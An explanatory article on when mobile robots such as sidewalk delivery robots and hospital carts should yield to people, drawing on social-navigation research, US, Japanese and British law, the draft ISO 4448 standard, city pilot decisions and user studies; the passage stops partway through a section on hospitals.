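# Whom a mobile robot should yield to in shared human spaces

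## What yielding means for a mobile robot

A mobile robot moves from place to place under the control of its own software. Delivery robots travel along sidewalks, while hospital carts, cleaning machines and robot guides work in corridors, doorways and lifts. People use the same spaces, and when a robot and a person meet in one too narrow for both, one has to go first. Yielding means slowing, stopping, moving aside or backing up to let the other pass first.

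The end of that definition matters most. A robot that halts in the middle of a doorway has stopped but hasn't yielded, because nobody can get past it. Road law similarly defines yielding by its effect on other drivers. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (Overheid.nl, 2016), a driver who must "give way" may not carry on if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly.

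Right-of-way is a rule, legal or customary, that settles who goes first when two parties need the same space. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right-of-Way* (1981), a definition in the state's motor vehicle law, describes it as the right of one vehicle or pedestrian to proceed in preference to another when their approach creates a danger of collision "unless one grants precedence to the other". The right is therefore useful only if the other party is willing to yield. Indoors, people mostly follow custom, so a robot's designer has to find out what the custom is.

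Engineers use the term social navigation for a robot reaching its goal while respecting the safety, comfort and customs of the people around it. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard, which is that the robot should reach its goal while leaving those people's experience no worse, or even better. Under a strict reading, a robot that makes someone wait three seconds does not meet this standard.

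That comfort depends partly on distance. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word "proxemics" for the study of how people perceive and use space, and explained why in *Proxemics* (1968). In robotics, the term also covers the distances people keep from machines. Francis and colleagues use an "intimate" distance of 0.45 metres and a "personal" distance of 1.2 metres, and accept that both shrink in a lift. Hall would have distrusted any fixed figure, since he found that a distance that feels crowded in one culture may not in another. He also found that people keep their distances largely without being aware of it, so asking pedestrians how much room they want will not help a designer much.

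### Where somebody has to go first

Most meetings between robots and people need no rule about who yields. *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses "conflict" only for a situation in which the parties will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. Six kinds of everyday encounter produce such conflicts, and people settle them in different ways.

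When two parties meet head-on in a wide corridor, both can keep moving if they choose compatible sides. That choice depends on the local passing side, the side on which people in a place usually pass one another. In a corridor too narrow for both, one of them has to wait or back up. Crossing paths are easier because a small change of speed usually lets one party go ahead of the other, but at a blind corner there may not be enough time to adjust.

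In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) call a doorway a capacity-one resource, a place that only one party can occupy at a time. Two people handle it almost without noticing. One slows just enough to let the other through, and neither strays far from a normal pace. This is hard for robots because their situations can be symmetric. If two robots with the same software approach a door from equal distances, they have the same information and incentives, so without something to break the tie, both may advance, both may wait, or they may alternate between the two.

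At a lift or the door of a room, custom often lets whoever is leaving go first. Francis and colleagues apply this custom to robots in their catalogue of test encounters. A robot that wants to enter an occupied room should let the person out first, but a robot that is leaving should go before a person who wants to enter. The researchers also suggest that when a robot and a person are both waiting outside a lift, the robot should take the initiative and invite the person to enter first.

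In overtaking, unlike in other encounters, the slower party may not know anybody is behind. Mirsky and colleagues noted that researchers had studied these rear-end conflicts least. In a queue, people go in order of arrival, so the rule is simple and the hard part is recognizing the queue. A robot that mistakes a line of standing people for a row of obstacles will drive round them to the front.

### A narrow sidewalk

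Most of these difficulties arise together when scaffolding narrows a sidewalk for 12 metres, leaving room for only one party, and a delivery robot arrives at one end and a person at the other. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second. The person may be an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second or a wheelchair user moving at 1.0. These figures are illustrative, and the speeds of robots and people vary widely.

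Nobody can turn aside between the poles, so if a person and the robot both enter, one has to reverse out. A wheelchair user who met the robot halfway would have to reverse six metres. The robot therefore has to decide whether to yield before it enters, and a good decision depends on how long each party would wait and how uncertain the robot's estimates are.

### Four steps, and a way to fail a person at each

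To make that choice, the robot repeatedly detects the people around it, predicts where they will go, plans its own path and speed, and moves. On the laboratory robots in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), the cycle of prediction and control ran 8 to 50 times a second, depending on how much computation the prediction needed.

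**Detection.** A robot cannot deliberately yield to somebody its sensors have missed. Engineers measure this failure by the miss rate, the share of people present whom a detector fails to find. The failure can be hard to notice from the robot's results. Stratton and colleagues had 80 people, two at a time, build towers of blocks at small tables in a 3.5-metre square, while an indoor robot drove among the tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. In one of the five conditions, the robot received no information about the people. It reached more goals per second in that condition than in any other, and people and robot together were more productive than with either of the two prediction methods that allow for cooperation between them. The people were walking around the robot, and they rated it as more uncomfortable than the robot with the best-liked prediction method. An operator who counted only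 completed trips would have ranked it first.

**Prediction.** The robot has to estimate where a person is heading and how fast they mean to go. The prediction methods in the same experiment looked 4.8 seconds ahead, a standard setting in the field, and were wrong by 0.9 to 1.5 metres on average, which is a large error in a room of that size. These averages measure only position error, so they don't show how well a method predicted the person's speed, which matters for yielding. Stratton and colleagues point out that a robot which underestimates a person's speed may conclude that it has time to pass in front, and then block them.

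The scaffolding example shows two further weaknesses. The walking adult covers less than seven of the 12 metres in 4.8 seconds, so a robot that predicts only that far ahead has to choose its action before it can forecast how the encounter ends. And if its software applies an adult's walking pace to everybody, it will predict that the wheelchair user clears the poles sooner than they actually do.

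**Planning.** The planner is the part of the software that chooses the robot's path and speed. It usually does so with a cost function, a formula that scores possible movements so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest score. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, write the general form as a sum:

total cost = own cost + λ × social cost

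The robot's own cost might be the time it takes to reach its goal. The social cost, weighted by λ, covers things such as personal space. Avoiding collisions is a separate, absolute condition in this formulation, so a robot with λ close to zero would still try not to touch anyone, but it would take every gap it could reach first. A planner can thus give a person too little weight even when detection and prediction have worked perfectly.

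The terms a designer leaves out of the social cost matter as much as λ. The formula that Stratton and colleagues used penalises distance from the goal, intrusion into personal space and crossing the edge of the work area. It has no term for the time a person spends waiting. At the scaffolding, a robot using that formula could keep somebody standing at a comfortable distance indefinitely without being penalised for the wait.

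A robot that correctly decides to yield can still fail to help the person if it doesn't make that decision clear. Suppose it stops short of the scaffolding to let the wheelchair user through. From 12 metres away, a robot that is waiting looks much like one that has broken down or is about to set off. The wheelchair user may therefore wait too, and then the robot has stopped for nothing. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish indirect communication, in which the robot signals with what it already has, such as by changing speed, from direct communication, which uses an added device, such as a projector that displays an arrow on the floor.

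Failures at different steps can reinforce one another. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the "reciprocal dance", in which a robot mispredicts a person and makes a surprising move. The person reacts in a way the robot also fails to predict, and the two dodge back and forth for a moment.

### Why a robot that always stops can block people

A rule that a robot should stop when in doubt can fail in crowds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) examines the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because every path it considers seems unsafe, although a usable path typically exists. The paper *Frozone* (2020) adds a variant in which the robot oscillates in place instead of halting.

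A robot can freeze in a crowd because its predictions are too uncertain. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area in which each person might be, and in a crowd those areas soon cover all the ground in front of it. Many researchers therefore tried to improve their predictions. Trautman argued that better prediction alone cannot solve the problem, because a robot that knows everyone's path perfectly can still freeze. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder and the planner treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through. Pedestrians get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this will eventually meet a crowd it cannot enter.

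Trautman tested planners for a wheeled robot in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. With nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people as cooperating with the robot did about as well as a human steering it by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

That is good evidence for open, crowded rooms, but it transfers badly to narrow ones. Stratton and colleagues scored how far each party moved to avoid a coming collision, with positive scores for helping and negative scores for making the collision more direct. In Toulouse the robot's average score was 0.183 and the people's was 0.024. In Michigan, with a much smaller robot, the scores were 0.032 and minus 0.041, so the people there, on average, made collisions slightly more direct. The sites differed in robot, age and culture,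 and the experiment cannot separate these causes. No participant whose age the study lists was older than 39. Still, the result is a reason not to solve the freezing problem by assuming that people will get out of the way, which people under the scaffolding could not do even if they wanted to.

Stopping is not a safe default there either. If the robot halts whenever a person comes near, it may stop in the mouth of the passage and block the person's way out, then stay there because the person is still close. An adult on foot may be able to step into the road, but a wheelchair user may be unable to get past a high kerb. A milder version of this occurred in the Michigan trials, where the robot repeatedly got stuck near the tables and blocked people trying to use them. To yield at the scaffolding, the robot has to stop somewhere that leaves the exit clear, or back up until the exit is clear.

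### Direct and indirect discrimination

A robot blocking the pavement is a nuisance to someone who can step off the kerb to get around it, but it stops someone who can't. British equality law has two concepts for this kind of unequal treatment, and both are useful well beyond Britain. They apply to whoever designs or runs the robot, since a machine has no legal duties.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as age, disability or ethnicity. Citizens Advice's public guide *Indirect discrimination* describes it as different treatment simply because of who you are. An operator would discriminate directly by programming the delivery robot to yield to people on foot but not to wheelchair users, on the ground that they take too long.

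Indirect discrimination can occur without such an instruction. Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everybody but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Suppose the robot waits ten seconds for anyone who has entered the passage and then drives in. The walking adult covers the 12 metres in about 8.6 seconds and gets through, but the wheelchair user needs 12 seconds and meets the robot between the poles. The employment adviser Acas lists age and disability as protected characteristics, though not speed of movement. A time limit that suits a brisk adult is hardest on people in those two groups.

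## What laws and standards require

Whether a ten-second limit like that is lawful depends on its effects and on the operator's reasons for it. Some laws set the order of passing directly. Those compared here cover delivery robots on public sidewalks and roads. They do not cover a hospital cart or a machine cleaning a shopping centre, so whoever runs the building usually decides who goes first.

### Whom a delivery robot must yield to

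American legislatures call a delivery robot a "personal delivery device", and several give it a pedestrian's legal status with less priority. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) gives it a pedestrian's rights and duties, but requires it to yield to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk and not "unreasonably interfere" with them. It keeps a pedestrian's right of way over cars, so a driver who must stop for a person at a crosswalk would normally have to stop for the robot too.

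The Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) has a broader rule, which requires a robot to yield to "all other traffic, including pedestrians". That includes cyclists and cars.

Pennsylvania's statute, as reprinted by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a robot in a pedestrian area to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" pedestrians and cyclists. *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, the state transportation department's guide for companies, mentions only yielding. A robot that steers past someone at a safe distance without slowing complies with the statute, but arguably not with the guide.

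Two other codes contain no express duty to yield to people on foot. Under the Code of the District of Columbia's *Personal delivery device operation*, a robot must not "interfere with pedestrian or bicycle traffic", but it must expressly yield only to vehicles approaching a crosswalk. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* forbids a robot to "block any public rights-of-way", which here means routes open to the public, not priority. Otherwise, a robot on a Virginia sidewalk has the same rights and responsibilities as a pedestrian, so under that section alone neither has priority when they meet head-on.

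Japan has had national rules since 1 April 2023. According to METI's *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, the economy ministry's summary of the amended Road Traffic Act, a "remotely operated small vehicle" travels where pedestrians do, follows their traffic rules and must give way to them. It must be incapable of exceeding 6 kilometres per hour, whereas the American speed limits only restrict how fast a company may run the robot. It must also have a stop button that people can easily press from the front or the back and that immediately cuts the motor. A pedestrian can therefore stop a robot that has failed to detect them, although in a narrow passage the stopped robot will be in the way.

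In England and Wales, section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 makes it an offence to drive a "carriage of any description" on a footpath beside a road. How this applies to a small robot is open to argument. The section doesn't set out who should yield, because it was written on the assumption that wheeled traffic would stay off the footpath. Companies are nevertheless running delivery robot trials on British pavements, including in London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

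| Place | Duty towards people on foot | Top speed in pedestrian areas | Limit on weight (without cargo) or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Yield | None in the operating section | None in the operating section |
| Texas | Yield, as to all other traffic | 10 mph; cities may lower it to 7 | No weight limit in the chapter |
| Pennsylvania | Yield or safely go around | 12 mph | 550 lb; 32 inches wide |
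| Washington, DC | Do not interfere | 10 mph | Under 50 lb |
| Virginia | Do not block public ways | 10 mph | None in the operating section |
| Japan | Yield | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high |

The speed and weight limits determine how much harm a failure to yield can do. Twelve miles per hour is 5.4 metres per second, nearly four times the pace of the walking adult at the scaffolding. An empty robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits carries about 16 times the kinetic energy of one at Washington's. Operators often drive well below the legal maximum. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026), for instance, describes robots that typically travel at under 5 mph. But a city that relies on operators to keep their speeds low has no remedy if they start driving faster.

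### Who answers for a robot that doesn't yield

Texas law is the most explicit about who counts as a robot's operator. While a robot is running, the law treats the company using it as the operator for the purpose of traffic offences. If an employee controls the robot outside the scope of their job, the employee becomes the operator instead. Ordering a delivery or dispatching the robot does not by itself make someone the operator.

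Establishing who broke a traffic rule does not settle who must compensate an injured pedestrian. These statutes mostly require insurance and leave fault to the general law. Florida, Texas and Virginia set the minimum cover at $100,000. In Florida and Virginia that sum applies to the "combined operations" of an operator's robots, while Pennsylvania requires $100,000 per incident, according to Pennsylvania Statutes' *Insurance and liability*. The difference could matter if a fleet injures more than one person. In Chicago, lawyers and city officials were still working out who would be liable when something went wrong, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

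A pedestrian who wants to complain also has to find the company and prove what happened. Florida, Texas and Virginia require an identifying number on the robot and a way to identify its owner or operator. Japanese operators must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before they start. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's leaflet for residents, *人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023), shows the notification number that each robot displays. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that notification is required because nobody is beside the robot, so the police need to know in advance whom to contact.

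Evidence of what the robot did is harder to get. One of the more useful local rules, in the municipal code of Auburn, Washington, requires the operator to give the police all the robot's video and logs of any incident involving an injury or at least $1,000 of property damage within 24 hours. Those records could show whether the robot detected the person and when it began to slow. The police would not receive them after a near miss in which a wheelchair user had to reverse.

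### What ISO 4448 adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a broader project on "public-area mobile robots", a term that covers machines traveling among bystanders indoors as well as outdoors, including hospital carts and cleaning machines. So far, the project offers little that a designer could apply directly. Its first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is a technical report, which explains a subject without setting requirements.

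ISO's experts distinguish social rights from right-of-way, which American statutes tend to conflate. In their view, a robot has no more claim to "social rights" than a bicycle does, but it may have right-of-way in particular circumstances. A rule that drivers must treat a robot at an intersection as a pedestrian governs traffic without giving the robot standing as a member of the public. Making a robot wait is therefore not unfair to the robot, and any burden falls on the people depending on it.

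The report also defines "shy distance", the minimum distance that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. An authority sets the base distance, which is then multiplied by a factor that depends on the situation. For example, a robot might pass another robot at half the shy distance but have to follow a person at three times that distance. If a city adopted the 1.2 metres that Francis and colleagues use for personal distance, a robot would have to stay 3.6 metres behind anyone it followed. It could not keep even 1.2 metres from a person it passed on a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide. The definition allows for this because it only requires the robot to try, but it therefore doesn't settle whether the robot should squeeze past or wait.

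A rule on yielding would most naturally belong in Part 7 of ISO 4448, on how robots behave on human pathways, but the ISO catalogue lists that part only as a proposal, received on 2 May 2024. Part 5, on robots' access to those pathways, has the same stage and date. Part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance during a trip, is further along, with a working group's draft. A buyer who asks for a robot that "complies with ISO 4448" is therefore relying on a yielding standard that does not yet exist.

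### What "yield to pedestrians" leaves open

The statutes don't give designers a complete rule to program, because none of the yielding duties above specifies the distance at which it begins. California has a rough test for a different machine, the self-balancing scooter that a person stands on. Under the California Vehicle Code, its rider must yield to pedestrians who are "close enough to constitute a hazard", expressly including disabled people using assistive devices. A hazard test works fairly well in the open, but at the scaffolding it applies too late, because a wheelchair user at the far end is in no danger when the robot enters.

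Timing is just as uncertain. Suppose the robot is at one end of the passage and needs eight seconds to get through, while a person is ten metres from the other end. The wheelchair user would take ten seconds to reach the passage, so the robot could go first without delaying them. The walking adult would arrive after about seven seconds and have to wait for about one second. If "yield" means that the person always goes first, the robot must wait 22 seconds for the wheelchair user, even though this saves them no time. If it means only that the robot must not cause danger or an abrupt change of speed, the robot may go ahead of both. The statutes do not settle which reading is right, and a court might reasonably take either view of the adult's one-second wait.

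Duties to yield are harder to apply when the pedestrian or the robot is standing still. Someone reading a phone in the middle of a Florida sidewalk is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, so a robot that followed the duty literally would wait until they moved. Pennsylvania's wording, "safely navigate around," avoids this problem. A robot that stops may satisfy a duty to yield but breach a duty not to obstruct. Texas lists both duties in consecutive lines, so stopping in the only gap doesn't guarantee compliance. Washington also requires the owner to remove a stalled robot within 24 hours, which is a long time if it is blocking the only step-free route.

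A duty to yield to "all" pedestrians includes no ranking for cases where their needs conflict. For example, if the robot has entered the passage with a wheelchair user close behind it and an adult comes in from the other end, the robot must either back up, which forces the wheelchair user to reverse too, or keep going, which forces the adult to retreat. The designer has to decide who gets priority, and British equality law would apply to that choice.

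According to PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), Pennsylvania's definition of "pedestrian" covers people on foot, people with a mobility-related disability using a wheelchair or powered mobility device, and personal delivery devices themselves. Read literally, this definition means that two robots that meet on a sidewalk must each yield to the other or go around. Where the passage is too narrow to go around, giving both robots the same legal duty creates the same deadlock that Chandra and colleagues described at a doorway. The North Carolina General Assembly avoided this by requiring robots to yield to all "human pedestrians", but its rule still leaves open which of two robots goes first.

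In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, Bern Grush, whom the Forum lists as project lead for ISO 4448, considers which robot should go first when two meet. The robots could negotiate by radio, with priority going to the first to arrive or the one with the more urgent cargo. Grush notes that a company might cheat by programming its robots to exaggerate their priority. Order of arrival therefore seems the better default, since cameras can check it without relying on anyone's claim about the cargo. Grush's larger complaint is that a rule that robots always give way is inadequate, because some carry emergency supplies or guide blind people.

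### Kerb ramps and clear width

The operating rules in the five American laws compared above do not cover kerb ramps or how much width a robot must leave free. Disability law partly fills this gap, but it places firmer duties on the city than on the company.

In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits state and local governments from excluding disabled people from public services. A federal appeals court held in *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002) that public sidewalks are among those services. Federal regulations also require governments to keep accessible features in working order, except during isolated or temporary interruptions due to maintenance or repairs. A city probably wouldn't violate these rules if a robot paused on a ramp for a few seconds. But if it let robots wait for orders at the foot of a ramp every lunchtime, it would have difficulty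 claiming the exception, since the robots wouldn't be there for maintenance or repairs.

The 2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design require an accessible walking surface to be at least 36 inches wide, except for short stretches that may narrow to 32. The standards apply to how a place is built, not to things moving through it, but they show how much room a wheelchair user needs. On a sidewalk 60 inches wide, a robot of Pennsylvania's maximum width leaves 28 inches if it keeps to one edge, or 14 on each side if it drives down the middle. Japan's narrower maximum of 70 centimetres would leave about 32 inches, still short of the 36, so a robot of either width cannot yield to a wheelchair user on such a sidewalk by stopping where it is.

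A claim against the company is harder because the part of the ADA that covers private businesses mainly protects people who want to use what the business offers, and a passer-by stuck behind a robot is not seeking a delivery. Britain's Equality Act raises a similar difficulty because its rules on services protect people who seek the service. However, the Act also covers public functions, so a council that authorizes robots is in a different position from the company. The practical solution is for the city to include requirements for the width and the ramps in its permit, for example by forbidding robots to wait on a ramp. The operator then has a clear duty that the city can enforce without a discrimination case.

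### What cities had decided by late 2026

Florida law prevents Coral Gables, near Miami, from banning delivery robots or limiting their number. The Miami Herald quoted a complaint there that the robots block narrow sidewalks and "straddle the center" of wider ones. The speaker also worried that robots that did not yield to adults would not yield to children. Texas cities may lower the robots' speed limit where 10 mph is unreasonable or unsafe, but only to 7 mph, more than twice an adult's walking pace.

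California cities have used more of their discretion. In spring 2026 the council in Glendale, north of Los Angeles, voted 3–2 for a moratorium on delivery robots. Officials wanted to learn who was operating the robots and how they affected residents and restaurants, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. The mayor, Ara Najarian, voted against the moratorium. He had seen the robots stop for pedestrians and saw no problem with them, according to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. The council was reacting partly to the growing number of robots. *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* (Fisher, 2026) put one company's fleet, that of Serve Robotics, at 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, up from two neighbourhoods in 2023.

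Culver City, on the other side of Los Angeles, did the opposite on 10 August 2026 and approved a one-year pilot. Its council will control the robots through service agreements with the companies. These agreements could include the conditions on ramps and width that state laws lack. Chicago also runs a pilot, which cannot continue past May 2027 unless the city council acts. In the meantime, individual wards can hold back deployment, as Alderman Daniel La Spata has done in the 1st Ward. Hoodline reported that the city had not yet worked out how to measure the robots' effect on older people and people with limited mobility.

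Accessibility concerns had already led Toronto's council to ban the robots from sidewalks and cycle lanes until a provincial pilot scheme was in place. The council's accessibility advisory committee had asked for restrictions (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). The pilot rules under discussion would have required robots to yield to pedestrians, but Councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam still called the pilot a hazard for children, older residents and people with low mobility or low vision, according to The Robot Report. Tiny Mile, one of the companies affected, had authorization from PennDOT by March 2025 to operate in Philadelphia with only remote monitoring.

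In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets called in October 2026 for an outright ban on pavement robots and cited a YouGov poll in support.

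## When a robot may go first

Most of these laws require the robot to give way to the person by default. This default is sound because a person who has to wait may be tired, in pain or late, while the robot itself loses nothing, and because passers-by did not choose to share the space with it. The custom of letting a robot leave a room first is an exception, but it depends on the robot's location rather than its task.

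Grush's objection to a blanket rule, in the World Economic Forum article, applies to robots that carry emergency supplies or guide blind people, an automated airport wheelchair whose passenger cannot steer it, and a police robot on its way to a security incident. The wheelchair and the guide robot are with the people they serve, which makes it much easier to judge whether they should go first.

### When the person is with the robot

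Grush thinks an automated wheelchair should have the same priority as a manual one, which seems right. If it meets a walking adult at the scaffolding, two people want the same space, and one of them is riding a robot. A planner that made every robot yield to every pedestrian would make the disabled passenger wait for everyone on foot. The planner should instead apply the rule that would hold if the passenger were steering.

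The same reasoning covers a robot guiding a blind person, which Grush would treat like a guide dog. The usual ways of yielding can also cause harm here, because the robot may back into the person or lead them to the edge of the kerb when it moves aside. As at the scaffolding, it has to decide before entering, and it must also allow for the person's width as well as its own.

Carrying a passenger doesn't justify precedence for every vehicle, though. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about an autonomous golf cart that carries passengers through a shopping mall or airport terminal at up to 9.5 mph. About half imagined walking near the cart and the others riding on it. All judged sketches of nine encounters.

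In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian who had other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Most people who imagined being the pedestrian said they would clear its path, but most who imagined being passengers wanted the cart to stay behind. Seven of the pedestrians' explanations mentioned letting a faster vehicle overtake, seven unease at being followed, six the risk of being hit, and only two the cart's right of way. An operator who sees people step aside could easily think they agree that the cart should go first, when they may just be uneasy about being followed.

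The passengers also rated asking a group of pedestrians to let the cart through as more dangerous and less appropriate than following the group, even though the passengers themselves would have benefited from going first. They were judging sketches, and someone about to miss a flight might answer differently. Still, the result suggests treating a wheelchair, which takes the place of walking, differently from a cart that only gets people across a terminal faster.

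### The person behind the robot

Priority is harder to decide when a robot acts for an absent person. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) begins with the observation that people rank robots below themselves and seldom give them priority in chance encounters. But a robot may be standing in a queue for its owner, or a remote user may be seeing, speaking and moving around through a telepresence robot. Making such a robot wait can make its owner or user wait too, with less consideration than they would have received in person.

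Bystanders often can't tell when a robot should go first, because they mostly can't see its task, how autonomous it is or who benefits from its work. Babel and colleagues conclude that in many cases people should treat the robot as they would treat the human it represents. Their concern is for that person, and they are not arguing for robot rights.

One study tested whether people consider the human involved with a machine when deciding whether to let it go first. The 86 participants, recruited online, read descriptions of eleven conflicts with service robots and self-driving cars, and rated how likely they were to give the machine priority, from 0 to 100%. The averages ranged from 29% for an empty self-driving car competing for a parking space to 83% for a robot ahead of them in a food queue. Participants then saw two of the situations again with a human visibly involved. The average rose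 by 20 percentage points when the car was full of people, and by 14 when a user was connected to a telepresence robot at a lift.

Visible human representation therefore raised the priority people said they would grant. The size of the effect is less certain, since everyone saw the version without a human first and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The 83% is not comparable with the other averages, because the robot was already ahead in the queue and people were asked whether they would accept its place, not whether they would give up their own. The distinction is useful to designers because a robot needs much less justification to keep its own turn than to take someone else's.

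Babel and colleagues call it a bias to give the empty car lower priority, because it could be on its way to collect just as many people. This is the weakest step in their argument, since people sitting in a car that is looking for a space are losing time now, while those the empty car will collect may be busy with something else, and it may not be collecting anyone. One participant said he would take the space unless the other car was carrying elderly or disabled people. That seems a reasonable distinction rather than a failure to consider the people an empty car serves.

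Making a robot wait can inconvenience someone who isn't there, and a designer should take that into account. But it doesn't follow that the absent person's claim equals that of the person standing there. If the delivery robot lets the wheelchair user through the scaffolding first, a customer's lunch arrives 12 seconds later, which the customer will probably not notice. If the robot goes first, the wheelchair user has to wait on the sidewalk for eight seconds and will notice the delay.

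Letting a robot represent its owner could also favor people who can afford one. Babel and colleagues accept that people may object more to waiting behind a wealthy person's shopping robot than behind one shopping for a disabled owner. They also ask whether somebody with several robots would accumulate several people's rights. In a queue, five robots could hold five places for one customer. Grush worries about a premium service whose customers bypass pedestrian congestion while everyone else waits.

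The exaggerated priority that Grush warned of would be hard to detect on a sidewalk, because pedestrians cannot see what a closed robot is carrying. Babel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could display its status and details of its passengers. That would help if the operator were honest, but a truthful display might reveal to everyone nearby that someone is ill or disabled. They also suggest, more radically, giving a robot the benefit of the doubt whenever its role is unclear. On a sidewalk, this would give nearly every robot delivering lunch the same priority as a person, and companies would have little reason to make their robots' roles clearer.

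They also suggest that medical delivery robots might have the same right as emergency vehicles not to be obstructed. A siren is a credible claim to priority because few vehicles may use one, but no comparable control exists for sidewalk robots. Grush adds that sirens on delivery robots would make a neighbourhood unbearable.

### What happens when a robot asks

If a robot has a good reason to go first, it could ask. Babel, Welsch and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 335 people (*A Robot Jumping the Queue*, 2024). Participants watched first-person videos in which a humanoid delivery robot arrived at a lift too small to share, and imagined being in a hurry with heavy shopping. Anyone whose robot took the lift first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen, so that the choice had a real consequence.

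Each participant first read a short text saying either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always do so. In one trial the robot made no request. In the next it either asked politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and explained that the food was getting cold. Participants said what they would do, and the robot then entered or waited regardless of their answer.

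Without a request, between 34% and 48% of the people in each group would have let the robot go first. All six groups were more willing after a request, but the increase was not statistically significant in the group whose robot gave a command and then waited.

| What participants expected | Request | What the robot then did | Would let it go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may not give way | Appeal | Entered | 83% |
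| It may not give way | Command | Entered | 65% |
| It will give way | Appeal | Waited | 68% |
| It will give way | Appeal | Entered | 62% |
| It will give way | Command | Waited | 50% |
| It will give way | Command | Entered | 56% |

The 83% seems to favour assertive robots, but it was not significantly higher than the 68% for a polite robot that people expected to wait and that did. It may also partly reflect resignation, since people have little reason to contest a lift with a robot they think will enter anyway. Babel and colleagues use the 83% to suggest changing what people expect of robots. However, participants found the robot less acceptable when it gave a command or went in first. Among those who expected it to wait, the people who had meant to take the lift themselves were especially unhappy when it went in.

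Participants also said how they would respond to a human courier who behaved the same way as the robot. When the courier waited politely, 86% said they would have given way, compared with 68% for the robot. This supports the claim that people give an errand less weight when a robot runs it, although participants had seen the robot on video and only imagined the courier.

A 30-second wait at a computer is easy for almost anyone, but the researchers point out that an assertive robot at a real lift could harm older people who need the lift or anyone who cannot stand for long. They suggest that a person should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame.

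How the robot asks matters too. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compared fifteen ways for a cleaning robot to deal with somebody in its path, including doing nothing. In the first online experiment, 61 people, most of them students, imagined blocking the robot while they put luggage into a station locker. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing for a party in a kitchen that the robot had to vacuum.

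At the station, every approach except the command "Step aside!" got more people to move than silent waiting, but none was more acceptable than waiting. When the robot promised to thank people audibly so that others would notice, 86% said they would move. When it grew louder to draw attention to the person in its way, only 41% would move before finishing their task, and 11% would not move at all. In the kitchen, about a third of participants refused to comply when the robot gave a command or threatened to go on strike.

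Only about 20 people rated each approach at the station, so small differences between polite phrases mean little. The failure of commands and threats is more convincing because it appeared in both settings. For public places, the researchers recommend explaining the robot's goal and the benefit of cooperating. They also recommend humour, even though they list it among the approaches that were neither effective nor accepted there.

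Their best advice is for the robot to check, before it speaks, whether the person has the space, time and physical ability to move.

### What happened in hospitals

The case for letting a robot go first should be strongest in hospitals, where some of what it carries is urgent. Hospitals have also used delivery robots for a long time. The AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, cites a manufacturer's figure that more than 150 hospitals have used its TUG robot. A TUG at MedStar Washington says "Please step aside" when something blocks its way.

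Whether staff put up with such a robot depends on where they work. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, found that post-partum units fitted a delivery robot into their routines, while medical units in the same hospital resisted it. Staff in the medical units had less tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Busy, cluttered corridors also led to breakdowns. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog account of the fieldwork, quotes a worker who stood aside for patients and found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on". The robot did not follow the staff's existing order of priority, which put patients first.

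Two robots that stopped whenever they came close to a person or object caused trouble in a Danish hospital. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, interviewed 26 employees and watched the robots haul carts of cutlery through the basement. The hospital had divided the corridors into one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for porters' trucks, but had not formally assigned the robots to either. The robots often drove slowly down the middle, and the porters couldn't get past.

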